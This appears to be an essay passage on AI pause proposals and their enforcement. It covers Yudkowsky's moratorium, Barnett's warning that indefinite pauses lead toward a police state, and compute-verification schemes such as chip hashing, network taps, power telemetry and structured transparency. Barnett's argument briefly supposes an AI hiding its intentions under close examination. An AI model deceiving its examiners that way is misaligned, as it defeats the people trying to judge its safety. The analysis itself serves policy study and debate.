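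On 29 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. Yudkowsky (2023) wrote in a TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that he had not signed because the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. Researchers had needed more than sixty years to get from the first ideas about AI to the 2023 systems, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take at least half as long.

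### What Yudkowsky asked for

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* proposes a worldwide moratorium with no end date. Governments would shut down all large training runs and all large clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. They would track every GPU sold and limit the computing power that anyone, including their own armed forces, could use to train a system. Yudkowsky would have liked to exempt AIs trained only on problems in biology, but he would drop the exemption if it complicated matters at all. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

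Yudkowsky gave the demand to track GPUs only four words and did not specify who would keep the records or what owners would have to report. He gave more detail about the limit on training, which would fall over the years to compensate for more efficient algorithms. His critics later argued from the same premise, that the limit has to tighten just to keep forbidding the same thing.

Much of the early argument on the Effective Altruism Forum was about the airstrikes. One participant objected that bombing a country that never signed a treaty isn't enforcing that treaty. Others compared the idea to the ban on biological weapons, whose supporters, they thought, would also have enforced it against countries that hadn't signed, after trying diplomacy and sanctions. Israel bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007, and neither attack started a war. Neither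 Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, as another reader pointed out, but China does. A commenter who put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 20 percent called the plan insane, but agreed that it made sense for someone who put the chance above 99 percent.

The dispute over this passage has continued. After an attack on the property of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the engineer John Alioto argued in a debate with Liron Shapira that Yudkowsky's words were violent rhetoric that had helped create the situation. Shapira replied that he and others who fear extinction are not calling for lawless violence, and that Yudkowsky was describing how any strictly enforced treaty has to work. In his own later defence, Yudkowsky similarly argued that law is a predictable kind of force.

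An airstrike also requires knowing where the target is. Intelligence agencies can find a building that holds tens of thousands of chips and uses as much electricity as a town. Finding two hundred chips in a warehouse would be much harder, and the dispute over surveillance was about whether agencies would one day need to do it.

### Why enforcement might have to grow

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the AI forecasting group Epoch (not the Barnett who co-wrote MIRI's research agenda), gave the fullest version of the argument in September 2023. He defined an indefinite pause as legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed expiry date. He put the chance that society would impose one at between 10 and 50 percent. Legislators might choose it openly or extend a pause that was meant to be short. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power,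 for instance, was supposed to last three months. Officials might also demand proof of safety that nobody could provide. Barnett thought this last route quite likely, because an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination.

Barnett then asked what it would take to keep such a pause going, since each country would gain by breaking it. Most governments would benefit from eliminating tax havens, but they have failed to do so because any single country can attract capital by cutting its tax rate. Barnett expected the reward for being the only country to develop AI to be far larger, perhaps enough to make that country richer than all the others combined within a decade.

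Meanwhile, violating a pause would become cheaper. Using an estimate of the computation a human brain performs, Barnett suggested that it should eventually be possible to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computing had halved every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, even if an international ban on making chips raised prices elevenfold, they would return to their old level within seven to ten years.

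Algorithms improve faster than hardware. Barnett cited an estimate that in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, the computation needed for a given performance halved about every nine months, though the uncertainty was wide. The table assumes that this rate also holds for the largest language models and that chips never improve on the H100. It starts from a model that needs 10²⁶ operations.

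| Years after the rule starts | Operations needed for the same ability | H100s needed to finish in ninety days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 43,000 |
| 3 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2,700 |
| 6 | 4 × 10²³ | 170 |
| 9 | 2 × 10²² | 11 |

At first, inspectors would have to watch a few dozen companies and governments. After six years they would also have to watch university departments and medium-sized firms, and soon after the ninth year, the eight H100s that Yudkowsky and Soares would leave unmonitored would be enough to build a prohibited system. Keeping the limit at 10²⁶ operations would avoid this, but after three years a developer could lawfully build a system that had once required sixteen times as many operations. One commentator observed that a fixed limit mostly slows the best-equipped companies and gives more competitors time to catch up.

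Barnett thought that small experiments and freely published papers produced most of the progress in algorithms. To stop that progress, he argued, a government would need unprecedented monitoring and a police force to suppress what people ordinarily consider free speech. He concluded that a pause probably could not last more than a few decades without a global police state, and he quoted Bostrom's description of the freedom tag as an illustration. He expected a slow decline in which each round of restrictions would fail and lead to a stricter one, and he did not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting this outcome.

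### Whether a pause could end before the police state began

The table assumes that research continues at its old speed during a pause. Some of Barnett's opponents thought that a ban would slow it sharply, because progress depends on billions of dollars from technology companies and investors, who would lose interest in a product they could not sell. If the halving time rose from nine months to three years, eight H100s would be enough only after 37 years. This disagreement is about where better algorithms come from. Closing the large clusters would slow progress much more if most of them come from large experiments than if they come from individuals with a few chips and a good idea.

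Other participants accepted the trend but doubted that a pause needed to last so long. North Korea got nuclear weapons despite the treaties, but decades later than it otherwise would have, and a similar delay for AI would give researchers a long time to work on safety. One wanted a moratorium that would lead to permanent oversight, under which developers could build whatever they had shown to be safe, much as the nuclear powers banned certain tests but continued laboratory work. Barnett replied that he was criticising people who had demanded an indefinite stop, and that he was much less certain about a short one.

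Scott Alexander was surprised by how effectively governments can stop an activity just by making it annoying. He thought regulation slowing progress in chips and algorithms for decades was more likely than the world becoming a police state. Barnett answered that most rules tolerate exceptions, whereas a pause that stopped AI in the United States but not in Singapore or Switzerland would have failed. He agreed that his argument was not conclusive over a few decades, but asked whether anyone could hold back AI for a century without extreme measures.

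One critic said that voters would give up the pause before they accepted totalitarian rule, so advocating a pause would barely raise the risk of totalitarianism. Barnett replied that about 26 percent of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, and that totalitarian states were enormously influential in the twentieth century. He also thought it odd to promote a policy on the grounds that it would never fully succeed. The critic's argument is plausible for democracies, where people could vote the restrictions out, but less reassuring for governments that don't hold elections, or that no longer want to once they have the monitoring system.

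Barnett agreed that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent, but he wanted strong evidence before supporting one. In 2023 he did not think the arguments for catastrophe provided it, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand ordinary morality about as well as an adult does. He compared supporters of a pause to Bertrand Russell, a pacifist who concluded after 1945 that the West should threaten Moscow with nuclear attack to bring about a world government, and later changed his mind. He also noted that many effective altruists had libertarian leanings about every technology except AI. He preferred compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences to deploy powerful systems.

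### A control regime as a catastrophe of its own

Supporters of a slowdown usually present a choice between accepting a large risk of extinction and greatly reducing it through a delay that hardly matters over cosmic time. A contributor to LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the choice depends on how governments bring about the delay. Some proposals would give one authority control over the world's supply of AI chips. He argued that the importance of the chips and the severity of the controls needed would give that authority great power. It might use that power to make its own rule permanent, a danger that is greater when democracies are already weakening. He thought that the future under such a regime could be worse than no future at all, and that its risks were probably significantly greater than those it was meant to prevent.

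This contributor, who had advised the US government on export controls for AI chips, rejected the comparison with uranium that Aguirre and others use. Uranium in bulk has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors who watch the fuel can prevent the bombs without monitoring people who use electricity. AI chips, by contrast, are general-purpose, so whoever controls access to them affects every person and industry that uses them. He had spent months looking for a technical method that would identify only the dangerous uses and leave the others private, and he concluded that there was probably none.

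He considered some export restrictions and know-your-customer rules justifiable, but argued that the risk grows with the severity of the measure. He doubted that a temporary halt could achieve its purpose, because researchers learn to make a technology safe largely by using it, as investigators learn from aircraft accidents. The remaining options were a permanent ban, which he thought would require a permanent totalitarian state, or dealing with problems as they arise. The aircraft analogy supports his conclusion only if AI accidents start small enough for people to survive and learn from them, which Yudkowsky denies.

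On either view, a regulator could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* is a set of very short stories about how this could happen. Some contradict others, so the author did not expect them all to come true, but did expect heavy regulation to produce more than one of the dynamics they describe. The author also thought that people who propose a policy without looking for its drawbacks, or who treat anyone who raises drawbacks as an opponent, are closer to propagandists than to participants in a debate.

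Critics not involved in the forums' arguments made related points in 2023. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, considered global controls on AI unwise and unlikely to work, because many countries would never agree to them. He also warned that measures against one existential risk can create others. He thought treaties and sanctions could still help with some malicious uses. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, objected to plans for licensing and monitoring the development of large models. He argued that an AI model, like a computer or a pen, is a general-purpose tool that no developer can make incapable of harm, so regulators should focus on how people use it. He said licensing would leave the full models to a few companies and governments and give everyone else only the products they chose to sell. He feared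 this would reverse the spread of knowledge and power that began with the Enlightenment.

Howard's argument is strongest for the models he was writing about, which help people do things they already wanted to do. It is weaker for a system that might act on its own, because a rule about use restrains only the user. Thierer's doubt that countries would agree applies to both kinds of system, though a treaty among the few countries with large clusters would be easier to reach than one among all countries.

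### "No one is proposing a surveillance state"

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI and wants governments to restrict the most powerful systems, denied in 2023 that anyone was proposing a global surveillance state. He cited a design by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit for checking large training runs as evidence that monitoring need not intrude on privacy. On this view, enforcement means monitoring specialised chips in data centres, which most people would never notice.

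In a separate exchange, one writer went further, saying she was somewhat sympathetic to banning computers altogether. She thought even that would not require a total surveillance state. A government would only have to notice chip factories and data centres and order them to close, backed by a democratic state's lawful force. Chip factories are hard to hide, and their owners can be told to stop without anyone watching their customers. Such a ban would also deprive the US National Security Agency and the Chinese Communist Party of the machines they use to watch people. She admitted that this depends on whether it is harder to build a benevolent AI or to restrain a powerful state. If building benevolent AI is easier, she could imagine spreading it widely instead.

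Her proposal avoids surveillance, but few people would accept the sacrifice it requires, and it applies only when chips are made. Chips already sold would continue to operate, and a government that wanted to collect them would need to know who had them. Yudkowsky's register of GPU sales is meant to provide that information.

One of Mowshowitz's readers was unconvinced by the denial. He quoted an AI policy specialist who had written that nobody had a plausible solution for a world with human-level AI that did not involve either global surveillance or globally centralised power. He pointed out that Shavit had called his own paper a high-level design, and that its guarantees depended on solving a list of open problems. He also expected monitoring to become more intrusive if engineers learned to train models over ordinary internet connections, since watching a few large sites would then miss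 that training. Even if a privacy-preserving method existed, he doubted that a government would choose it over one that let officials see more.

The same reader had a deeper objection, independent of these points. He expected people to rely increasingly on AI systems to think and act effectively. A government that decides which systems above a certain level of intelligence may exist, he argued, would be able to ban minds it dislikes and would control the most important resource on earth. He allowed that such control might still be necessary to prevent some other catastrophe, but he wanted its supporters to admit that it increases the risk of a catastrophe caused by governments.

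### Proposals, later enforcement and misuse

Mowshowitz and his critics were often arguing about different claims:

- supporters of a pause were asking in 2023 for a system that watches everybody;
- a pause that lasted long enough would eventually need such a system;
- a government could use even a limited system to decide which AIs, and whose AIs, may exist.

The claim about what supporters were asking for is wrong about the TIME essay, and Mowshowitz was right to reject it. Yudkowsky's demands covered computing clusters, training runs and chip sales. They would have made no difference to people who had no part in these, unless a dispute over a data centre led to war.

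The claim about later enforcement depends on how long the pause lasts and how fast computing requirements fall, and the denial doesn't address it. Yudkowsky's proposal to lower the limit over time concedes that enforcement would have to widen. Supporters can answer the claim only by explaining what would end the pause, or by accepting that monitoring will reach researchers and owners of small amounts of hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares accepted this in 2025, when they called for a limit of about eight H100s and a ban on some research. The 2026 dispute over a "surveillance state" is largely about whether a plan with a definite end can avoid monitoring both groups.

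Misuse would be a danger even if hardware requirements never fell. An agency that approves every large training run could refuse one because it disliked the developer's politics, without looking at any private individual's data. Several commenters in 2023 also suspected that armed forces would quietly exempt themselves and that nobody could sue over a secret project. Yudkowsky's proposal had ruled out military exemptions, but enforcing that rule would require someone outside the military with the power to inspect military projects. Privacy technology would help limit what officials can see, but it would not stop them from refusing permission for bad reasons.

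### What has happened to the premise about hardware

Hardware requirements have continued to fall. At the end of 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model in under two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The run used about 2.8 million chip-hours and cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding earlier research. By outside estimates, it took roughly a sixth of the computation that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 in 2022, and V3 did better than the original GPT-4 on most tests. A sixfold fall in a little over two years is one halving every ten or eleven months, close to the rate that Barnett borrowed from computer vision. This is only one comparison, and it probably understates the trend because V3 was the better model.

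A hobbyist still could not have trained such a model, because eight H100s would need about forty years to provide the same number of chip-hours. Many firms, universities and rich individuals had become able to train one, but inspectors looking for clusters of a thousand chips would still have found most of them.

The London policy institute Chatham House argues in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that raw computing power is increasingly not the only source of AI progress. Developers can also improve algorithms, design models better and reduce the computation needed to answer each request, which makes AI cheaper and available on more kinds of device. This wider availability matters most for a pause that starts late, because a government that wanted to stop people running a capable model at home would have to find their machines.

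Tracking sales has proved difficult too. Chatham House says chip smuggling is reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serving as grey markets for China. Yudkowsky's register would show the first buyer of each chip, but not where the buyer's broker sent it. This smuggling gives governments a reason to ask for the chips' current location, which reveals more about their owners than a sales record does.

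Mowshowitz's reader was also partly right about training over the internet. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a ten-billion-parameter model on up to 112 H100s spread across three continents. The run used less than a thousandth of the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order, so it does not show that anyone could hide a leading model this way. Frontier companies still train in very large data centres, where a dangerous new ability would probably appear years before small groups could reproduce it. A government that watched only those sites would get a warning, but it would then have to decide how far to extend its monitoring to smaller developers as the ability spread.

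Falling AI prices also make surveillance cheaper. According to a 2026 estimate, the price of a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold a year, so the government could use AI to understand what is happening everywhere in the United States for $3 billion a year later and $300 million the year after that. If the estimate is even roughly right, cost will not protect people from surveillance for long, and the limits will have to come from law.

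## Checking what AI chips are doing without reading the data

Laws that limit surveillance work only if officials obey them, so some engineers have tried to build part of the limit into the monitoring equipment. They want inspectors to be able to check whether a data centre is following a rule about AI without seeing its data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model DeepMind described in 2022, set out the design on which much of this work builds. Mowshowitz cited it when he denied that anyone was proposing a surveillance state.

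Shavit points out that training a useful model takes the same hardware as training one for criminal purposes, and that the two differ at most in code and data. A government that cannot tell them apart may restrict both. He thought this was already happening with the US export controls of October 2022, which denied advanced chips to China partly because someone might use them for weapons or human rights abuses. If the US and China could agree on permitted uses and verify compliance, the US might lift some of the restrictions. On this view, monitoring is less coercive than a ban. A libertarian can accept that when a ban is the real alternative, but the argument does not justify monitoring chips that nobody was going to ban.

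Shavit also calls the framework non-coercive, because it works only while the chip's owner keeps taking part. That is a fair description of a treaty between states but fits a company less well, because a government can fine or prosecute a company that drops out, and he would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

### Fingerprints of a model

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model's weights do not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a share. Under Shavit's scheme, software built into each chip would pause the chip's work at random moments, copy its share of the weights to storage that the chip's owner controls, and compute a hash of the copy. A hash is a short code that identifies data. The same data always give the same code, and nobody can reconstruct the data from it. The inspector would receive the hash, while the owner would keep the weights.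 In the paper's worked examples, each chip does this about once every ten days.

The owner would also keep a transcript of each training run, containing the settings, the training data in the order it was used, and copies of the whole model at intervals. The inspector would at first get only hashes of the transcript. Later, the owner would have to show that the transcript accounts for the weights the chip recorded. Inventing a different history that ends in the same weights should be extremely difficult, because even a rough copy of one chip's share of the weights could have more than 2 to the power of a million possible values.

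Repeating the whole run to check the transcript would take as much computing as the original, so the checkers would pick a few pairs of consecutive copies of the model, repeat only the training between them, and see whether they arrive at nearly the same weights. They would do this on a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides have vetted and that has no connection to the outside world. The owner would load the real transcript there, and programs would confirm that it matches the hashes. Other programs would then test whether the run followed the rules, for example by checking how many operations it used or whether the data included code for cyberattacks. The inspector would see the results without reading the transcript.

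As of 2023, nobody had proved such a check secure. Shavit described the known methods as rules of thumb and listed developing a rigorous one as an open problem. The scheme also requires a directory of who owns each data-centre chip. Inspectors would keep it accurate by checking serial numbers, and signals confirming a chip's location could help.

Shavit leaves personal computers out of the scheme. He admits that small models can do serious harm, but preventing that harm at the hardware level would mean policing what citizens do on their own machines, which he considers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". He also thinks it is an advantage that the scheme can't stop small-scale training, because this makes it less useful to an authoritarian government.

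### How many chips the inspectors would open

Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of an owner's chips, because a large training run uses many chips and finding one of them is enough to detect it. Suppose a fraction *f* of the chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors choose *s* chips at random. The chance that none of the chosen chips took part is (1 − *f*)^*s*, so the chance of finding at least one that did is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*s*. If 1 percent of the chips took part and inspectors examine 300, the chance of detecting the run is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent.

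This result hardly depends on how many chips the owner has, but it does depend on the share that took part. If only 0.1 percent did, the inspectors would have to open about 3,000 chips to be equally sure. Inspecting a chip that took part also reveals nothing about the run unless the chip recorded something during it. If chips made one recording every ten days on average, about 95 percent of them would have one after a month, and 300 inspections would then succeed about 94 percent of the time.

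If an owner has 100,000 chips, 300 inspections leave 99.7 percent of them untouched. Choosing the chips at random also protects customers, because an official cannot pick the chip that served someone he dislikes. But this is still a search without prior suspicion, and even when a violation has occurred, about 297 of the 300 inspected chips will have had nothing to do with it.

Record-keeping would cover many more training runs than inspection. Owners could not know in advance which chips inspectors would choose, and a chip's share of the weights does not show whether the run was large or small, so they would have to keep transcripts of small runs on monitored chips too. A graduate student who trained a modest model on a monitored university cluster would have to store her data and settings, even though an inspector would probably never ask for them. Shavit wanted to exempt some chips for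 teaching and small-scale research but left open how to confirm that people used them only for that.

The number of inspections also depends heavily on the compute threshold. The table uses Shavit's figures for a world with 10 million data-centre chips, where inspectors want a 90 percent chance of detecting a training run within thirty days of its end. The last column follows from his assumption that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year.

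| Operations in the training run | H100s needed to finish in a year at full speed | Chips to inspect each year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 6,020 | 6 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 77,200 | 77 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ (Google's PaLM, 2022) | 82 | 299,000 | 300 |
| 3.1 × 10²³ (OpenAI's GPT-3, 2020) | 10 | 2.4 million | 2,400 |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had about 280 active inspectors in 2021. An agency of that size could police training runs of 10²⁵ operations, but to police runs the size of GPT-3, it would have to grow almost ninefold and inspect about a quarter of the world's chips every year. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a still lower limit of eight H100s. Enforcing it by inspecting a sample of chips would be expensive unless governments first gathered most chips into a few sites, which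 they also want.

### Six layers of verification

Sampling chips is only one source of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research and eighteen expert interviews to describe six largely independent ways for states to check one another's use of thousands of chips over several months. The checks are meant to show that declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared ones. The table lists all six, and its last column is an inference from the kind of evidence each produces.

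| Layer | What the monitors collect | What a dishonest monitor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Logs of what each chip did | Little from hashes alone; the model and its training data if he obtained the originals |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Anything the chips exchange, unless the device hashes it first |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements | When a site is busy and roughly what kind of work it does |
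| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | What colleagues have done and said |
| Interviews | Answers to inspectors' questions | Employees' opinions and loyalties as well as their work |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, hacked files, informants | Almost anything about the people he targets |

Baker and colleagues think a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and several together would cover one another's weaknesses. But they expect the layers that use chips, taps and sensors to remain open to cheating until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that use people need the least preparation, because whistleblower programmes and interviews are simple and have precedents, and states already run intelligence services.

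A government that wanted to verify an agreement next year would have to rely mostly on watching and questioning people, which is awkward for anyone who supports verification because it would watch machines instead. Whistleblowing is probably the easiest of these methods for a libertarian to accept, because informants volunteer and Baker and colleagues would restrict the programmes to narrow subjects. Interviews are harder to accept. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detectors might make them more reliable, but warn that governments could abuse the technology.

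The paper warns that, without adequate restraint, verification could compromise sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power. It proposes confining verification to large-scale computing, thoroughly vetting every tap and sensor, and requiring several parties to approve any penalty that a verification device could carry out by itself.

### Network taps and what the operator must keep

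*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes a hash of each piece of incoming and outgoing data and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. An optical splitter gives the data centre's operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the operator can confirm that no data are leaving with the hashes. Neither side has to trust a chip made by the other.

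The hashes prove nothing until they are compared with the original data, so an auditor chooses some at random and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there repeat the declared work and check that the same request to the same model produces the answer the tap recorded. The auditor does not see the request or the answer. Repeating a computation exactly is still difficult on AI chips, and Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem to other researchers.

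The sampling formula applies here too. If an operator has misreported 0.1 percent of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is. For a service that handles a billion records, the secure facility would process about one in 310,000.

Cankaya and colleagues assume that the operator stores everything the device has hashed for as long as the agreement requires. They designed the system mainly for traffic between AI models and outside customers, so the archive would contain what people asked and what the AI answered. Some companies promise customers not to keep such data, and they could not honour that promise for any traffic the scheme covers. The inspectors could not read the archive, but a thief might steal it, a court might order the company to hand over part of it, or an employee might look through it.

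A dishonest inspector could learn only a limited amount from the hashes. He would see how many records passed and when, and he could check a guess at a record's exact contents by hashing it, but long or unpredictable messages would be too hard to guess. Taps on the cables between the chips would carry more risk, because they would capture the numbers a model computes with as it runs. Cankaya and colleagues leave such taps for a later paper, as an additional safeguard. Their proposal covers every customer of a data centre at once, which is why taps also matter to Plan A, a proposal that would tap most AI use.

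### Power, temperature and activity

The least intrusive monitors never read the data a chip is processing. In 2023, Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or doing unrelated work, such as climate modelling. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, show that ordinary readings from the chip are usually enough. Nvidia's chips already report nine quantities, including power draw, temperature, memory in use and how busy the processor is. The researchers took readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, from laptop chips to those in the newest data centres. The runs included training, inference and other work, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers then taught a program to recognise training from the readings.

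The program was right 98.2 percent of the time. It identified 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of everything else as training. It works because training on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as only processing it. A model answering a request processes the text once in a forward direction. To learn from the same text, it must also work backwards to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward step.

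False alarms matter for privacy because they expose lawful work to closer inspection. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 chips, 100 of which are training a model in breach of a rule while the others do permitted work of other kinds. The program would correctly flag about 99 chips and wrongly flag about 303, so only about one alarm in four would be genuine. If the company then read the flagged customers' data, most of those customers would be innocent. Checking again later would clear many of them if the errors were random, but would not help a customer whose lawful work resembles training. Rahman and Tajdari note that whoever runs the program can adjust its sensitivity, and that a regulator would probably tolerate more false alarms than a cloud company would.

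A snooping operator with these readings would learn when a customer is working, how many chips she is using and whether she is training a model, but would not see the model, the data or the code. Physical measurements can reveal more, though. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 study in which researchers worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. One reading a second is probably too infrequent for that, but a monitor with permission to measure power might later want to measure it more often.

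The readings are also useless if the chip's owner can change them. For one desktop machine, the researchers compared the reported power with measurements from a smart plug at the wall. A regulator would need chips that sign their own readings and prevent the owner from altering the software that produces them. The owner would lose some control over his property, though much less than with a chip that enforces limits itself.

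A meter that measures a whole facility's electricity use reveals less than one closer to the chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested such a meter in simulation. With at least two readings a second, the method detected 96 percent or more of undisguised training runs at a site whose operator had declared only inference, with false alarms 1 percent of the time. Someone who misused the meter could learn when a company trains its models, which would interest competitors, but hardly anything about a particular customer of a shared site.

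None of these meters can show what a model is for. They can help enforce a rule against training, or against training above a certain size, but not a rule against certain kinds of research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses how inspectors might detect research that an agreement prohibits. One option is to have software read the content of all inference: users' prompts, the tools the AI uses and its answers. AI companies already run such software to find prohibited uses of their own products. According to the paper, adding AI research to the prohibited uses would probably be easy, but proving to outside inspectors that the software covers everything would be much harder. How closely a monitor has to look therefore depends on the rule, and governments can rely on the more private power meters only if they restrict the amount of computing rather than the kind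 of research.

### Which methods are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty proposed mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Methods that use information somebody already collects get the best ratings.

- Cloud companies' billing records, which show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, are deployable now, though no company can see what its customers do elsewhere.
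- Classifiers that recognise training are deployable where the operator cooperates, and near-term where he might not.
- Power monitoring is deployable for finding large clusters of chips, and near-term for telling AI from other heavy computing.
- Meters inside the chip that count its operations require research and development.

In April 2026, Ansari knew of no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues published a simulated result in October that starts to fill that gap, but it doesn't show how well the method would work at a real site with many tenants.

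Two of the least mature mechanisms in Ansari's survey are mathematical proofs of how a model was trained, which Shavit's scheme depends on, and operation counters. Ansari cites an estimate that the counters would take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. If chip companies had started in early 2026, the counters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari warns that a few companies may not dominate chip manufacturing for much longer than that, and a rule requiring new hardware is easiest to impose while they do. The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues describe exist only as a design. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but the sealed facility and the method for repeating computations would still have to be developed after that.

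In July 2026, AI-company staff wrote a letter asking for tools to pace AI development, but the most private ways of checking what AI chips are doing are not ready. If governments acted on the letter at once, they would have to rely on coarse power readings, the employees themselves, and billing records, which identify customers by name.

### The dangers that Sastry and Heim named

Sastry and colleagues listed workload monitoring as one way to govern AI through compute, provided it protects privacy. They wrote that naive versions could be "potentially disastrous" for privacy and human rights. People now do much of their work, politics, health care and leisure on computers, so almost any record of computing can expose something private. Even in a large data centre, customers expect the cloud company not to look at their work.

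Reporting to a regulator would also put commercial secrets at risk. A regulator that received reports from every leading developer would know more about the state of AI than any of them, and spies would try hard to break in. Employees who left for a company or another country could take that knowledge with them. Sastry and colleagues point out that a leak could help others develop the abilities the regulator was trying to contain. The risk of leaks should therefore worry people who fear AI as much as it worries companies, and it gives both a reason to want inspectors who learn very little.

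The largest concern raised in the paper is concentrated power. Many people and organisations control computing power today, and central authority over large amounts of it would put an increasingly important resource in fewer hands. Companies might capture the regulator, and a government might use its authority to suppress dissent.

Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards. The most effective for ordinary people is the exemption for small-scale computing, which also covers chips that are not for AI. In 2022, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of the advanced chips produced and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Early in 2024, renting enough compute for 10²⁶ operations would have cost at least $100 million. Sastry and colleagues would also use privacy-preserving technology, restrict compute only to prevent harms too large to compensate for afterwards, and review the controls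 at least once a year. They want the law itself to limit what regulators may ask for and from whom, with judicial review, whistleblower protection, internal inspectors and public reports.

Exempting small-scale computing is a stronger safeguard than the others because it does not depend on how officials behave from day to day, but it has two weaknesses. First, the paper acknowledges that people might someday train dangerous models on many linked gaming chips, which would make consumer hardware harder to exempt. Second, the exemption protects people who own small machines, but most people use AI on somebody else's large ones. When a woman asks a chatbot about her illness, the model that answers her runs in a data centre, and whether monitoring reaches her depends on what the monitors there collect.

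### Structured transparency and who can change the question

Structured transparency refers to arrangements that let each party learn only what it needs for an agreed purpose. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) divides the task into five parts, and *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) explains them by comparing them to sending a letter. Input privacy is the envelope, which keeps others from reading the letter on its way. Output privacy means leaving sensitive personal details out of the letter. Input verification is the signature, and output verification is a wax seal that shows nobody has tampered with the contents. Flow governance is like sending the letter in a safe that only the intended recipient can open.

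In the schemes for AI chips, the sealed cluster provides input privacy, and a short answer about compliance provides output privacy. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a regulator might receive as little as one bit, a yes or a no. The hashes verify the input, because the operator cannot substitute different data without changing them. Both sides can trust the output if they can inspect the program that produces it.

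Flow governance concerns who decides what information flows and for what purpose. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* points out that a system can satisfy the other four requirements and still leave open "what authority can *modify* the flow". Suppose the program in the sealed cluster checks whether a training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Someone with authority over the program could change it to check whether the training data include a banned newspaper, or whether a customer's prompts mention a protest. The cluster would still be sealed, the hashes would still match and the regulator would still receive one bit.

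Limiting each answer to one bit also gives less privacy if the regulator may ask repeatedly. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question can halve the number of possibilities, so twenty questions are enough to pick one record out of a million. A privacy guarantee therefore has to limit the number of questions as well as the length of each answer.

Technical privacy lasts only as long as the people who run the system keep to the design. There is some reason to expect that they will in a treaty between rivals. If the United States and China both had to approve every change to the program, each would have a motive to refuse a question that exposed its own companies, and either could use the optical splitter in the design by Cankaya and colleagues to detect extra data leaving. This resembles Bostrom's requirement that independent parties consent, with the advantage that the parties are real opponents.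 The protection is weaker inside one country, because the government that inspects can also change the law, license the data centre and punish a company that objects.

Customers are in a worse position than either of the two parties in the technical papers, which describe equipment designed so that the party proving compliance and the party verifying it cannot cheat each other. The customers' requests fill the operator's archive, but they are not one of those parties. By the standard of *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, everyone with a legitimate concern about how the information is used should have a guarantee, which would include customers. Publishing the program and letting customers challenge changes in court would partly meet this standard. Otherwise, if a government and a company agreed to search the archive for something new, customers might never find out.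 To be sure of staying out of the archive, they would have to run a model with published weights on their own machines.

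## Chips that enforce a limit without reporting on anyone

The checks that Shavit and his successors designed leave records that somebody could later search. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, takes the danger from AI seriously but distrusts central control. In *d/acc* (2025), an essay on his website, he describes a switch that could stop most of the world's AI computing without revealing who was using the computers or for what. He would want it only if convinced that better defences and legal liability would not be enough.

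### Defence first, then liability

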